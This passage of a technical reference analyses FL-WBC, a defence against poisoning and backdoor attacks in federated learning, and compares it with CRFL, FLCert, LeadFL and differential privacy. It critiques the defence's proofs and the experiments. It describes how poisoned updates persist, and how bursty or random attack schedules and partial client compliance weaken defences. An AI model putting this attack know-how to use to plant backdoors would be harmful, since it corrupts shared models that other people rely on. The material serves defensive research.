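To undo an attack, a client would need to know what value a parameter had before the attack, or would have had without it. FL-WBC keeps copies of the parameters from the last two local steps, but uses them only to calculate the change between those steps. The client makes both copies after it receives the shared model, so if that model was poisoned, the copies are too.

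The added noise is as likely to raise a parameter as to lower it. If an attack has moved an unused parameter from 0.3 to 1.3, its expected value stays at 1.3 however many rounds of noise follow. The noise only spreads the possible values around 1.3.

$\delta$ is the difference between the models produced by a clean history and an attacked one. If the client adds identical noise to a parameter in a flat direction in both histories, the noise cancels in the subtraction and $\delta$ does not change. If the noise is independent in the two histories, $\delta$ varies at random but its average does not shrink.

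Noise could still weaken the attack by blurring it, but it would probably blur the combined effect of many parameters less than the shift in any one of them. At the gradient size of 0.04 estimated above, 19 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 move a parameter by at most about 0.008. If half the uploads are malicious, the average shifts by about 0.004, which is close to the noise of 0.005 that remains after a round of FL-WBC. However, an attack moves many parameters in a coordinated way, so their effects on the planted answer add up, while independent noise mostly cancels. In the extreme case where 10,000 parameters all matter equally and all move in the attacker's favour, the combined effect of the shifts is 10,000 times that of one, while the combined noise is typically only about 100 times that of one parameter.

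Sun and colleagues instead intend the noise to change the Hessian, so that flat directions become curved and honest training begins to correct the damage there. This is possible in a neural network because the Hessian depends on the parameters. The algorithm alone does not guarantee it, however, because the client adds noise to the parameters, not the Hessian. In the earlier example with the constant Hessian $\mathrm{diag}(2, 0)$, noise moves the second parameter but never gives it any curvature. The robustness theorem assumes that the noise changes the curvature of a real network enough, but this needs to be tested empirically.

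Later defences intervene differently. LeadFL, by Zhu and colleagues, adds a term to the local loss that acts on the Hessian. Fed-CBE, by Li, Shen and colleagues (2026), periodically resets whole layers of the network in alternation, which is a much larger intervention than adding noise to single parameters.

### The difference from differential privacy

Adding noise to a model is also the standard method of differential privacy, which limits how much a result can reveal about any one person's data. In federated learning, the method first clips each update, scaling it down if its length exceeds a fixed limit, and then adds enough noise to hide a contribution of that size. In the local version each client adds the noise, while in the central version the server adds it to the combined model. *Code source de flwr.clientapp.mod.localdp_mod*, the source code of a component in the federated-learning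 framework Flower, implements the local version by clipping the client's update and adding noise to the parameters before they go to the server.

FL-WBC adds noise during training, so the remaining steps of the round can correct a disturbance that harms the client's own task. The component in Flower adds noise after training, so any correction has to wait for a later round. FL-WBC also has no clipping step to limit how far one person's data can move the parameters. Without that limit, no fixed amount of noise can guarantee to hide that person's influence, so FL-WBC does not provide differential privacy, even though it uses a kind of noise commonly used for that purpose.

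Differential privacy normally adds noise to all parameters, because any of them might reveal private information. Zhang proposes that clients protect only the large gradients, which carry the most sensitive information, to reduce the loss of accuracy. FL-WBC makes nearly the opposite choice and favours parameters whose gradients change little, because noise there should do the least harm to the main task.

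Sun and colleagues compared FL-WBC with both versions of differential privacy and attributed its better balance of accuracy and robustness to this selectivity. This explanation is plausible for small values of $s$, where the mask excludes many parameters. It needs more support at $s = 0.4$, because the mask may let most of the noise through and the methods also differ in clipping, which could affect the result. A direct test would compare FL-WBC with and without the mask, keeping the total amount of noise and everything else the same.

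## What do FL-WBC's theorems prove?

Sun and colleagues prove two theorems about FL-WBC. Theorem 1 shows that training with the added noise still approaches the minimum of the loss. Theorem 2, which they call a "certified robustness guarantee", gives a lower bound on how far the attack effect $\delta$ moves from where the attack left it, but $\delta$ can move a long way without getting smaller.

### Theorem 1: training still converges

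Theorem 1 makes four assumptions about every client's loss. The loss is smooth, so its curvature never exceeds a constant $L$. It is strongly convex, so it curves upwards in every direction with a curvature of at least $\mu > 0$. The gradient on a single batch varies around the client's full gradient with a variance of at most $\sigma_k^2$, and its expected squared length is at most $G^2$. The learning rate has to shrink as $\eta_{t,i} = 2/(\mu(\gamma + tI + i))$, where $\kappa = L/\mu$ and $\gamma$ is the larger of $8\kappa$ and $I$. After $T$ rounds,

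$$\mathbb{E}[F(W_T)] - F^* \le \frac{2\kappa}{\gamma + TI}\left(\frac{B}{\mu} + \frac{\mu\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\|W_0 - W^*\|^2\right).$$

The left side is the expected gap between the loss and its minimum $F^*$, which lies at $W^*$. The bound falls roughly in proportion to $1/T$. The noise level $s$ enters through $B$:

$$B = 6L\Gamma + \left[\frac{4I^2}{K} + 8(I-1)^2\right](G^2 + s^2) + \sum_{k=1}^{N} (p^k)^2(\sigma_k^2 + s^2).$$

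$\Gamma$ measures how much the clients' data disagree, and it is zero if the same parameters are best for every client. Since $s^2$ is always added to $\sigma_k^2$ or $G^2$, the noise has the same effect on the bound as more variable or longer gradients. If gradients have a length of about 5, the clipping limit in the comparison with differential privacy, $G^2$ is about 25. At $s = 0.4$, $s^2$ is 0.16, so the noise would raise the bound by less than 1%.

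That figure depends on a mistake in the proof. The noise $\Upsilon$ has one entry for every parameter, and the expected square of each entry is $s^2$. The expected squared length of the whole matrix is therefore $s^2$ times the number of parameters, but the proof sets it equal to $s^2$. For the 13,248 parameters in the convolutional layers of the Fashion-MNIST network, the correct value at $s = 0.4$ is about 2,120, which is 85 times $G^2$. The theorem still holds because the corrected bound also falls as $1/T$, but it no longer shows that the noise has little effect on convergence.

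The assumption of strong convexity is a more serious problem. A strongly convex loss has exactly one minimum, but a neural network's loss generally has several equally good ones, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the parameters but not the network's outputs. The assumption also removes the problem that FL-WBC is supposed to solve. If a client's loss curves upwards in every direction, its full Hessian has no kernel. The Hessian for a single batch could still have one, but no direction could be flat for all of the client's batches, and ordinary honest training would gradually remove the damage.

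The experiments also keep the learning rate fixed at 0.01, which Theorem 1 does not cover. At a fixed rate, the effect of the noise never vanishes. In one client's training, a parameter with curvature 2 that receives the full noise at every step would end up fluctuating randomly around the minimum with a standard deviation of about 0.02, which may be harmless.

### Theorem 2: the attack effect moves

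Suppose an attack takes place in round $t_{adv}$ and nobody attacks again up to round $T$. For FedAvg with FL-WBC, Theorem 2 states that

$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat\delta_T - \hat\delta_{t_{adv}}\|^2 \ge \frac{P\,I\,s}{K}\sum_{t=t_{adv}+1}^{T}\eta_{t,I-1}^2\,\Lambda_t.$$

The left side is the expected squared distance between the estimated attack effect just after the attack and the estimated effect in round $T$. On the right, $I$ is the number of local steps, $K$ the number of clients per round, and $\eta_{t,I-1}$ the learning rate at the last local step of round $t$. Here $s$ is the variance of the noise, so a standard deviation of 0.4 gives $s = 0.16$. Sun and colleagues do not define $P$, but it is presumably the number of parameters. $\Lambda_t$ is a lower bound on the expected squared size of the attack effect during round $t$.

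The bound grows with more noise, more local steps and higher learning rates. The dependence on learning rate conflicts with Theorem 1, which requires the rate to fall during training. Under Theorem 1's schedule, the sum of the squared rates stays finite however long training continues, and it is smaller the later the attack comes, so the guaranteed distance can be close to zero for an attack late in training.

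There seems to be no published criticism of Theorem 2. The objections that follow are this reference's own analysis.

### Distance is not recovery

Recovery means that $\delta$ goes to zero. Theorem 2 guarantees only that $\delta$ ends up some distance from its starting point, in any direction. Suppose the attack leaves $\delta = (1, 0)$:

| Later $\delta$ | Squared distance from $(1, 0)$ | State of the damage |
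|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | 0 | unchanged |
| $(0.5, 0)$ | 0.25 | half gone |
| $(0, 0)$ | 1 | all gone |
| $(3, 0)$ | 4 | three times as large |
| $(1, 5)$ | 25 | intact, with a further change added |

Complete recovery gives a squared distance of exactly 1, so a guarantee of more than 1 would rule out complete recovery. Above 1, a larger distance indicates less efficient mitigation, although Sun and colleagues write that it indicates more efficient mitigation.

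The theorem assumes that the damage $\delta$ has an expected squared size of at least $\Lambda_t$ in every round, so its guarantee is strongest when the damage persists. If the defence removed the damage, $\Lambda_t$ would have to fall to zero and the bound would stop growing.

Another assumption is that the elements of $H\delta$ have mean zero and are independent between rounds and clients. Each local step changes $\delta$ by $-\eta H\delta$, which points back towards zero wherever the loss curves upwards. If the changes average to zero instead, $\delta$ takes a random walk. For a given $\delta$ just after the attack,

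$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat\delta_T\|^2 = \|\hat\delta_{t_{adv}}\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|\hat\delta_T - \hat\delta_{t_{adv}}\|^2.$$

On this reading, the theorem's assumptions imply that the expected squared size of the attack effect grows by at least the guaranteed amount.

### The assumption about the Hessian

The remaining assumption is that FL-WBC makes the Hessian "nearly full-rank", meaning that it has almost no kernel. Sun and colleagues write this as $\mathbb{E}\|H'a\|^2/P \ge s\|a\|^2$ for any vector $a$, where $H'$ is the Hessian after the defence. FL-WBC aims to disturb the kernel, so this assumption is close to what the theorem ought to prove, and Sun and colleagues do not derive it from the noise.

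The assumption is also very strong. With $s = 0.16$ and $P = 13{,}248$, it implies a typical curvature of at least 46 in every direction. If that curvature were positive and steady, each step at a learning rate of 0.01 would remove 46% of the damage, and ten steps would remove 99.8%. For a model with a million parameters, the typical curvature would be at least 400. A step at the same learning rate would then multiply the damage by $1 - 4 = -3$, and training would become unstable.

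The noise probably does not change the Hessian's role in this way. If the clean and attacked histories use the same noise draw and mask, the noise cancels, and each step multiplies $\delta$ by $\mathbf{I} - \eta H$, as it does without the defence. The proof of Theorem 2 also uses this factor, with no separate noise term, so the noise helps only through the assumption about $H'$.

The mask can differ between the two histories, because a parameter's gradient may change by less than $|\Upsilon|$ in one and by more in the other. Only one copy of the parameter then receives noise. This changes $\delta$ by $\eta\Upsilon$ in that parameter, and the change does not tend to undo the attack.

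FL-WBC could still work by randomly perturbing the model's parameters. Honest training corrects noise that harms ordinary predictions, but no honest client trains the model to keep the false label for the attacker's image. The noise could therefore disrupt that label while $\delta$ stays as large as before, though this benefit would not come from a repaired Hessian.

The best reply is that noise moves the model to points where the Hessian is different. Consider the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}x^2y^2$ at the point $x = 0$, $y = 1$, where it is flat in $y$. If noise moves $x$ to 0.017, roughly what a client's noise can add up to in a round, the curvature in $y$ becomes $x^2$, or about 0.0003. Halving the damage to $y$ at a learning rate of 0.01 would then take about 240,000 steps. But if a thousand parameters interact with $y$ as $x$ does, the curvature is about 0.29, and halving the damage takes only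 about 240 steps, or about 13 rounds. The noise might therefore create useful curvature in a large network.

The planted answers fade faster with FL-WBC in the tests by Sun and colleagues, but both explanations predict this. A simulation could distinguish between them by running the clean and attacked histories with the same noise and tracking the size of $\delta$. If the noise repairs the Hessian, $\delta$ should shrink faster than it does without the defence. If random movement is responsible, the planted answers should fade while $\delta$ stays about the same size.

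### Certificates on predictions

In machine learning, a robustness certificate is usually a guarantee about a model's predictions. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021) proved one for federated learning in *CRFL*. It guarantees that, for a given test input, the model trained under attack predicts the same label as one trained without the attack, as long as the attacker's change to the training data is small enough.

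After each round of CRFL, the server scales the shared model down if its parameter norm exceeds a limit $\rho_t$, then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_t$ to every parameter. When training ends, the server makes 1,000 noisy copies of the final model and labels each test input by a vote among them.

The proof has two parts. The training noise turns the shared model into a probability distribution, and Xie and colleagues bound the divergence between the distributions with and without the attack. They then show that a small enough divergence cannot change the winner of the vote. Suppose one malicious client attacks in a single round. It has weight $p$ in the average, takes $I$ local steps at learning rate $\eta$, adds the trigger to a share $q$ of its data and multiplies its update by $c$. The certificate covers every trigger whose size is below

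$$\mathrm{RAD} = \frac{\sigma}{c\,p\,I\,\eta\,q\,L_Z}\sqrt{\frac{-\log\left(1 - (\sqrt{v_A} - \sqrt{v_B})^2\right)}{2\prod_t \left(2\Phi(\rho_t/\sigma_t) - 1\right)}}.$$

Here $v_A$ is a lower bound on the winning label's share of the vote, $v_B$ is an upper bound on the runner-up's share, and $L_Z$ bounds how strongly the gradient responds to a change in the data. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the product runs over the rounds after the attack.

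In the standard experiment on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one of 20 clients is malicious, with $I = 30$, $\eta = 0.001$, $q = 0.05$, $c = 10$ and $\sigma = 0.01$. If the bounds on the vote are 0.7 and 0.1, the radius is about 1.29. The attacker's trigger has size 0.1, so it cannot change that prediction. If the attacker scaled its update by 100 instead of 10, the radius would shrink to about 0.13.

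The product should represent recovery through later honest rounds, since each factor below 1 enlarges the radius. But $\rho_t/\sigma_t$ is at least 200 in this experiment, so every factor is practically 1. Xie and colleagues found that more rounds did not raise the largest certified radius and attributed this to the numerical calculation of $\Phi$, but exact arithmetic would hardly help because the factors' true values are that close to 1.

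A simulation that trained the model both with and without an attack gives a more direct sign of recovery. The distance between the two models, which is the size of $\delta$, fell in the rounds after the attack. A theorem about recovery would need to bound this distance from above.

CRFL's proof also relies on narrow assumptions, namely a convex loss and a single round in which all malicious clients attack together, and Xie and colleagues tested CRFL only on logistic regression. CRFL guarantees only that the certified prediction matches the clean model's prediction, which can itself be wrong. Still, a user can interpret this guarantee directly, whereas Theorem 2 of FL-WBC gives no limit on how often the model repeats the attacker's labels.

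More noise gives a larger radius but a less accurate model. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) reports that CRFL stopped a backdoor attack called F3BA once the certified radius exceeded the size of the trigger, but with a huge loss of accuracy. *A Whole-Process Certifiably Robust Aggregation Method Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) claims a better trade-off. In one comparison with 20 clients, its method reached a radius of 4.54 and an accuracy of 76.8%, while CRFL reached 0.15 and 71.6%. Some of the radii it lists for CRFL are negative, which the formula above cannot produce, so the paper's radii may be on a different scale.

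FLCert certifies predictions by training several models on different groups of clients and letting them vote, as Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Model Stability Defense Against Model Poisoning in Federated Learning*. Suppose ten groups share no clients and eight of their models vote for the right label. Two malicious clients can corrupt at most two of those votes, so the right label still wins by at least six to four. This argument does not depend on the shape of the loss or on what the malicious clients send, but it requires training ten models.

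Client-side defences have other kinds of guarantee. Zhu and colleagues state LeadFL's guarantee as a certified radius. *FLIP* (2022) bounds how much its defence changes the loss on backdoored and clean data, and shows how accurately clients must reconstruct the trigger for the defence to work. Its analysis covers a simplified federated setting.

A certificate against all backdoors in a neural network would be hard to obtain. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) proves that, under a condition on one of the network's layers, a network with adversarial examples (slightly altered inputs that it misclassifies) also has a backdoor. Certifying that a network has no backdoor is therefore at least as hard as certifying that it has no adversarial examples.

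## How well has FL-WBC worked in tests, and at what cost?

In the 2021 experiments by Sun and colleagues, models recovered from an attack within one to five rounds when honest clients used FL-WBC. The defence also reduced main-task accuracy, by under 3% in the easiest case and under 15% in the hardest. The loss was greatest when clients held different kinds of data and the model had to recover quickly.

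### The 2021 experiments

In these experiments, five of the 100 clients were malicious. They attacked together in about one round in ten, alongside five honest clients. Training lasted 500 rounds on Fashion-MNIST and 1,000 on CIFAR-10, so there were about 50 attacks per run on the first and 100 on the second. The networks were small. The one for CIFAR-10 had two convolutional and three fully connected layers, with probably fewer than 50,000 parameters.

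The malicious clients tried to make the model mislabel either one image or ten. Sun and colleagues compared FL-WBC with the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean, and central and local differential privacy. They varied the noise level from 0.1 to 1 for FL-WBC and from 0.1 to 10 for differential privacy. They fixed the clipping limits for differential privacy at values from earlier work, so better limits might have narrowed the gap between the methods.

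The FL-WBC paper measures recovery in "attack mitigation rounds", the number of rounds after an attack until its effect falls below a threshold. When the attack targets one image, the model's confidence in the wrong label has to fall below 50%. When it targets ten, the share of those images that receive the attacker's labels has to fall below the model's error rate on ordinary test images.

Both thresholds are lenient. In a task with ten classes, a false label with a probability of 49% can still be the most probable one, so the model may still give the wrong answer after the attack counts as mitigated. When the attack targets ten images, a model that gets 35% of ordinary test images wrong passes the threshold even if it gives the attacker's labels to three of the ten. An unpoisoned model would give those labels far less often, because its errors would be spread over nine wrong classes.

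The second threshold also rises as accuracy falls. If a defence raises the error rate from 35% to 45%, four of the ten false labels can remain. Sun and colleagues do not say whether they used the error rate of the defended model, but if they did, the measure favoured differential privacy over FL-WBC, because differential privacy lost more accuracy.

### How quickly the models recovered

The table gives the main results. Sun and colleagues state the losses as upper or lower limits and do not say whether the losses are in percentage points.

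| Target images | Data | FL-WBC | Differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | IID | 1 round, loss under 5% | more than 5 rounds at a loss under 5% |
| 1 | non-IID | up to 5 rounds, loss under 5% | more than 10 rounds at a loss under 5% |
| 1 | non-IID | up to 2 rounds, loss under 15% | more than 3 rounds at a loss under 30% |
| 10 | IID | 1 round, loss under 3% | 1 round, loss over 9% |
| 10 | non-IID | 1 round, loss under 10% | 1 round, loss over 40% |

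FL-WBC did better than differential privacy in every row, and the gap is too wide for the choice of threshold to explain. It is less clear how much the result depends on the target images chosen. With one target, the experiment tests only one false label per dataset, and Sun and colleagues do not report how many times they repeated the runs or how much the results varied.

With robust aggregation alone, a single false label persisted for more than ten rounds, even when the trimmed mean dropped 80% of the uploads. With ten target images, the models recovered, but slowly. The next table shows how many rounds recovery took and the share of uploads that the trimmed mean dropped at each end.

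| Server's rule | Fashion-MNIST, IID | Fashion-MNIST, non-IID | CIFAR-10, IID | CIFAR-10, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean, 10% | 7 | 9 | 8 | more than 10 |
| Trimmed mean, 20% | 7 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Trimmed mean, 40% | 6 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Median | 5 | 7 | 6 | 8 |

After an adversarial round there are no malicious uploads left to remove, so the recovery in this table must come mainly from honest training. The median and the heavier trimming probably helped by letting in less poison during the attack. The table has no row for plain averaging, which would show how much the model recovers without any defence.

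A few rounds' difference in recovery time matters because attacks were so frequent in these experiments. Suppose every attack succeeds and recovery always takes $m$ rounds. At the end of a randomly chosen round, the model is poisoned if an attack took place in that round or in the previous $m-1$ rounds, which has probability $1 - 0.9^m$. This probability is 10% if recovery takes one round, 19% if it takes two, 41% if it takes five and 57% if it takes eight. FL-WBC cannot reduce it below 10%, because honest clients can only start to correct the model in the round after the attack.

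On non-IID data, an operator who accepts an accuracy loss of under 5% could have a poisoned model about 40% of the time. Halving that time would take more noise, which could lower accuracy by up to 15%. If attacks came once in a thousand rounds instead of once in ten, the model would be poisoned only about 0.5% of the time even with the slower recovery, and the extra noise would hardly be worth the lost accuracy.

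Sun and colleagues plotted misclassification confidence only for the first 60 rounds of training, when the model is still changing quickly. Attacks at that stage may fade more easily than later ones, as the first attack did in the team's check of the Hessian explanation. All the defences went through the same early rounds, so this cannot explain FL-WBC's advantage over the others, but the recovery times may be too optimistic for a model that has nearly finished training.

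### FL-WBC together with the median

FL-WBC is meant to complement a defence on the server. Sun and colleagues tested it with median aggregation, using a noise level of 0.4 and one target image. The model recovered within one round on IID data and within five on non-IID data, and it lost less than 7% of its accuracy.

These recovery times match the best ones for FL-WBC alone at a loss of under 5%. The experiment shows that FL-WBC still works when the server takes the median, but provides no evidence that adding the median helps. This is to be expected when half the clients in an adversarial round are malicious, because the median then fails to filter out the poisoned updates. The combination should be more useful against one or two malicious clients per round, because the median would stop many of those attacks and FL-WBC would have to deal only with the rest.

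### "Nearly no accuracy drop"

In their abstract, Sun and colleagues write that FL-WBC mitigates attacks within five rounds "with nearly no accuracy drop under both IID and non-IID settings". Their detailed results support a weaker claim. The description may fit a loss of under 3% on IID data, but a loss of 5% is harder to call negligible, since a model that falls from 90% to 85% accuracy makes 50% more mistakes. The abstract also omits that recovering in one or two rounds on non-IID data reduced accuracy by up to 10% with ten target images and up to 15% with one.

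The published figures are upper limits, so the true losses may be much smaller. A loss reported as "less than 5%" could be 1%. But the loss occurs even if the model is never attacked.

Defences on the server can also reduce accuracy. In an image test without any attack, Dao and colleagues measured an accuracy of 74.8% with plain averaging, 70.8% with the trimmed mean and 54.1% with the median. The trimmed mean lost 4 percentage points, close to FL-WBC's upper limit of 5% in the 2021 tests, and the median lost 20.7, about four times that limit. The models and data distributions differed, so the comparison is only a rough guide to the size of such losses.

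### What the experiments left out

Sun and colleagues did not test backdoors with triggers. They write that the defence extends easily to these attacks because the formula for the attack effect $\delta$ also covers them, but the formula describes how damage persists, not how well random noise removes it.

A backdoor could be easier or harder to remove than false labels. If ten false labels are easier to remove than one because they take up more of the parameter space, a backdoor might be easier still, since it has to work on every image that carries the trigger. But a target image resembles the honest clients' own images, so training on those may help to correct its label once noise has weakened the false one. Honest clients have no images with the trigger, so their training would help much less against a backdoor.

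The experiments also covered only image classification with small networks. Dao and colleagues, by comparison, use ResNet-18, which has millions of parameters, for CIFAR-10, and their benchmark includes next-word prediction and tweet classification. FL-WBC might behave quite differently on such models. A larger network has more directions in which damage can persist, but also more parameters that can interact with those directions when clients add noise.

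FL-WBC's recovery times are also a poor guide to how it handles frequent attacks. Sun and colleagues had all the malicious clients attack in the same round, then left an average of nine rounds without an attack. With the random selection that Dao and colleagues use on CIFAR-10, about two rounds in three contain at least one malicious client, though usually only one or two. Each attack is weaker, but the attacks are often too close together even for a defence that needs only one round to recover.

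Whether an attack appears to work can depend on the schedule by which malicious clients take part. Dao and colleagues re-tested an attack in which each malicious client plants one part of a trigger. In the original experiments, the clients always attacked together, and the attack did better than one with a single fixed trigger. When the server picked clients at random, the divided trigger did worse, with a success rate on FEMNIST of 0.2%, against 65.2% for the fixed one. Sun and colleagues tested defences against the same kind of coordinated attack, so the ranking of those defences could also change under random selection.

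The tests also differ in when the attacks begin. In Sun and colleagues' tests, an attack could occur in any round from the start, while Dao and colleagues first train the CIFAR-10 model for 2,000 rounds without an attacker. In a model that has settled, gradients change little from step to step, so the FL-WBC mask would let nearly all of the noise through. The defence would disturb more of the network than it does early in training, and it might reduce accuracy more.

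### Tests by other researchers

The results so far come from the team that designed the defence. Independent tests are especially valuable in this field because published results have often depended on coding errors. Dao and colleagues found that most implementations of backdoor attacks add the trigger after normalising the image, although a real attacker would have to add it before. The code for one attack, A3FL, allowed pixel values from −2 to 2, although only values from 0 to 1 are possible, and the attack became much weaker once Dao and colleagues corrected this. The code for Neurotoxin used the same data to train the backdoor and to measure its success. In a later version of the benchmark paper (2026), Dao and colleagues conclude that such errors inflated the reported performance of several attacks.

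These errors concern attacks and do not imply that the FL-WBC code contains similar ones, but they show that a single set of results from a method's own developers is limited evidence. Results also depend on the test settings. Papers in the field differ in the number of clients, the share that are malicious, the distribution of the data and the frequency of attacks, so a defence can look strong in the one setting its designers chose.

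The benchmark reports no results for FL-WBC. Dao and colleagues implemented one client-side defence but do not say which, and their result tables cover only robust aggregation and methods that detect suspicious updates. The benchmark is therefore not evidence that FL-WBC works or that it fails.

Zhu and colleagues compared FL-WBC with their own defence, LeadFL, in 2023. Such comparisons are useful, but developers have a reason to tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. A neutral test would run FL-WBC at several noise levels, as Sun and colleagues did, and report the accuracy and attack success rate for each. In a test at a single level, FL-WBC could appear too weak against attacks or seem to lose too much accuracy just because that level was wrong for the task.

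### Honest clients have to take part

FL-WBC assumes that every honest client adds the noise. In *Parameter Disparities Dissection for Backdoor Defense in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2024), Huang, Ye and colleagues criticise client-side defences in general for relying on clients to follow a special training rule, which they call a strong assumption. They argue that such rules can conflict with other changes to local training, such as those that deal with non-IID data, and that malicious clients can refuse to follow the rules.

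The last objection is weak against FL-WBC, because its threat model already lets malicious clients train as they like and the defence relies on honest clients that train after the attack. The objection about conflicts only partly applies. FL-WBC adds noise after a gradient step and does not change the loss that the client minimises, so a client could combine it with an extra term in the loss. Combining it with an optimiser such as Adam, which sets a separate step size for each parameter, would be harder. The difference between two successive parameter updates would no longer give the change in the gradient, so the client would have to store the gradients themselves.

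The first objection is the serious one, because a server can distribute the training software but may not be able to check what a device runs. Some clients may use old software, and others may leave out the noise because it makes the model fit their own data slightly less well. Huang and colleagues' defence does not entirely avoid this problem, because it relies on each client to calculate how important each parameter is for its own data. The server uses these values to find the malicious clients.

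Averaging makes partial compliance a problem. As estimated earlier, a client's noise can add up to a standard deviation of about 0.017 per parameter in a round. If $m$ of the $K$ clients in a round add noise independently, and all have equal weight, the noise left in the shared model has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{0.017\sqrt{m}}{K}.$$

With ten clients, this gives noise of 0.0054 if all comply, 0.0038 if five do, and 0.0017 if only one does. The noise falls more slowly than the number of compliant clients, but when only one client complies it is less than a third of its full strength.

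The formula also implies that the noise gets weaker as more clients take part in each round. With 100 clients per round, the number that Dao and colleagues use for next-word prediction, the noise falls to 0.0017 even if every client complies. To restore it to 0.0054, each client would have to raise its noise level from 0.4 to about 1.3, which is higher than any level Sun and colleagues tested.

The effect of round size on FL-WBC depends on why the defence works. If its noise blurs the planted labels in the shared model, it should become weaker as rounds grow larger. If the noise instead gives the clients' losses more curvature, each client removes some of the damage from its own copy. These corrections all point the same way and averaging preserves them, so the defence would work just as well in large rounds if every client applied it. Partial compliance would then be the greater problem.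 If one client in ten removes half of the damage from its copy and the others remove none, only 5% of the damage disappears from the average. Sun and colleagues had ten clients in every round, so their results don't show which explanation is right. Repeating the experiment with 100 clients per round would be a simple way to find out.

Partial compliance weakens FL-WBC even more if the server takes the median of each parameter across clients. Damage is expected to survive in parameters that no honest client's data affect, and clients that do not use FL-WBC return these parameters unchanged. If at most four of ten clients add noise to such a parameter, the median is the unchanged value, and the server discards the noise. When the server uses the median, FL-WBC can therefore change these parameters only if at least half of the clients comply.

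### Leakage of clients' data

Noise and robust aggregation can also affect privacy. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2025) studies a malicious client that tries to reconstruct other clients' images. Updates contain traces of the data that produced them, and a client can calculate a round's combined update by comparing two successive versions of the shared model. Reconstruction is easier while the model is poorly trained, so a malicious client can send poisoned updates to hold training back. A defence that slows training may unintentionally help the attacker.

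The experiments used ten clients, which all trained in every round on strongly non-IID data from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They measured how far the reconstructed images were from the real ones and averaged the results over five runs. When clients used local differential privacy, stronger noise made the reconstructions more accurate during the first 20 rounds. In later rounds the relation was more complicated, and strong noise could protect the data. Median, Krum and two other server defences also made reconstruction easier when the malicious client only observed, and often when it planted a backdoor. Among the exceptions, the median improved privacy on Fashion-MNIST against an attacker that reversed the direction of its updates, because it stopped the attack. Where a defence weakened privacy, it improved the quality of the reconstructed images by 10 to 15% compared with no defence.

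Yue and colleagues did not test FL-WBC, but the mechanism they describe could apply to it. Their clients added noise with a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.28 to each entry of the gradient, and final accuracy on Fashion-MNIST fell from 73.4% without a defence to between 65.1% and 59.2%. FL-WBC at a noise level of 0.4 draws larger noise, but its mask removes some of it and there is no clipping to slow training further. Sun and colleagues report smaller losses of accuracy, which suggests that FL-WBC slows training less, and this would limit the leak. Its noise may also hide less, since it tends to fall on parameters whose gradients hardly change between batches, and those probably reveal little about a client's images.

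## How do later client-side defences stop the effect from lasting?

FL-WBC relies on random noise to give the honest clients' losses more curvature. LeadFL (Zhu and colleagues, 2023) is designed to change the curvature directly. *FedDefender* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2023) and MSDFL (Guo and colleagues) instead train models to keep predicting well after an attack has changed their parameters. The two aims can conflict, because a model that reacts little to damage may also be slow to correct it.

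### LeadFL and the "nullified" Hessian

An honest LeadFL client minimises its usual loss plus a regularisation term, a penalty that steers training towards models whose Hessian $H$ has a chosen property. The penalty pushes the curvature in one direction, whereas FL-WBC's noise is as likely to lower it as to raise it.

Zhu and colleagues write in their abstract that the term ensures the Hessian "is nullified", and Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues describe it the same way in their survey. Taken literally, this would make attacks last longer, because every direction lies in the kernel of $H$ when $H$ is zero, and honest training then leaves the attack effect $\delta$ unchanged.

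In the propagation formula, each local step multiplies $\delta$ by $\mathbf{I} - \eta H$, so the damage disappears if this matrix is zero. A defence based on the formula therefore has to push $H$ towards $\mathbf{I}/\eta$, a curvature of $1/\eta$ in every direction. "Nullified" probably refers to $\mathbf{I} - \eta H$ rather than $H$, since setting $H$ to zero would leave $\delta$ unchanged.

A model with one parameter $w$ and the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}hw^2$ has curvature $h$ everywhere. The table starts from $\delta = 1$ and uses a learning rate of 0.1.

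| Curvature $h$ | Factor $1 - \eta h$ | $\delta$ after one step | $\delta$ after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.107 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.001 |
| 20 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 25 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 57.7 |

At a curvature of 10, a single step removes all the damage. Above 10, each step overshoots, and above 20 the damage grows. The ideal curvature is therefore half the value at which training becomes unstable.

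No penalty could reach this ideal in a real network. At a learning rate of 0.01, the curvature would have to be 100 in every direction. With a batch of 32 images and ten classes, the main part of the Hessian, which comes from the first derivatives of the network's outputs, can have curvature in at most $32 \times 9 = 288$ independent directions, out of more than 13,000 in the small Fashion-MNIST network. The rest of the Hessian, which comes from the outputs' second derivatives, would have to supply all the remaining curvature.

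Even a partial change could help a great deal. In the earlier example of a nearly flat direction, with curvature 0.01, damage took over 360 rounds to halve at a learning rate of 0.01. If the penalty raised that curvature to 1, the damage would halve in fewer than four rounds.

A client also needs a way to calculate such a penalty without the full Hessian. One standard method uses a random vector $v$ whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1:

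$$\mathbb{E}\,\|(\mathbf{I} - \eta H)v\|^2 = \|\mathbf{I} - \eta H\|_F^2.$$

The right side is the sum of the matrix's squared entries. The client can estimate $Hv$ by moving the parameters a small distance along $v$ and measuring how the gradient changes, which takes one extra gradient calculation. Reducing the penalty takes more computation, because the penalty's gradient depends on how the curvature changes. That gradient can be very large where the curvature changes quickly, so a client would normally clip it to keep the penalty from outweighing the main task.

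### Bursty attacks

Zhu and colleagues designed LeadFL for bursty attacks, in which the number of malicious clients varies sharply between rounds. Server rules usually tolerate a fixed number of malicious clients per round. For example, a server might receive ten updates per round and drop the two highest and two lowest values of each parameter. If two malicious clients send extreme values in every round, the rule removes all of those values. If five malicious clients send them in only two of every five rounds, the average is still two per round, but three extreme values remain in each round that is attacked.

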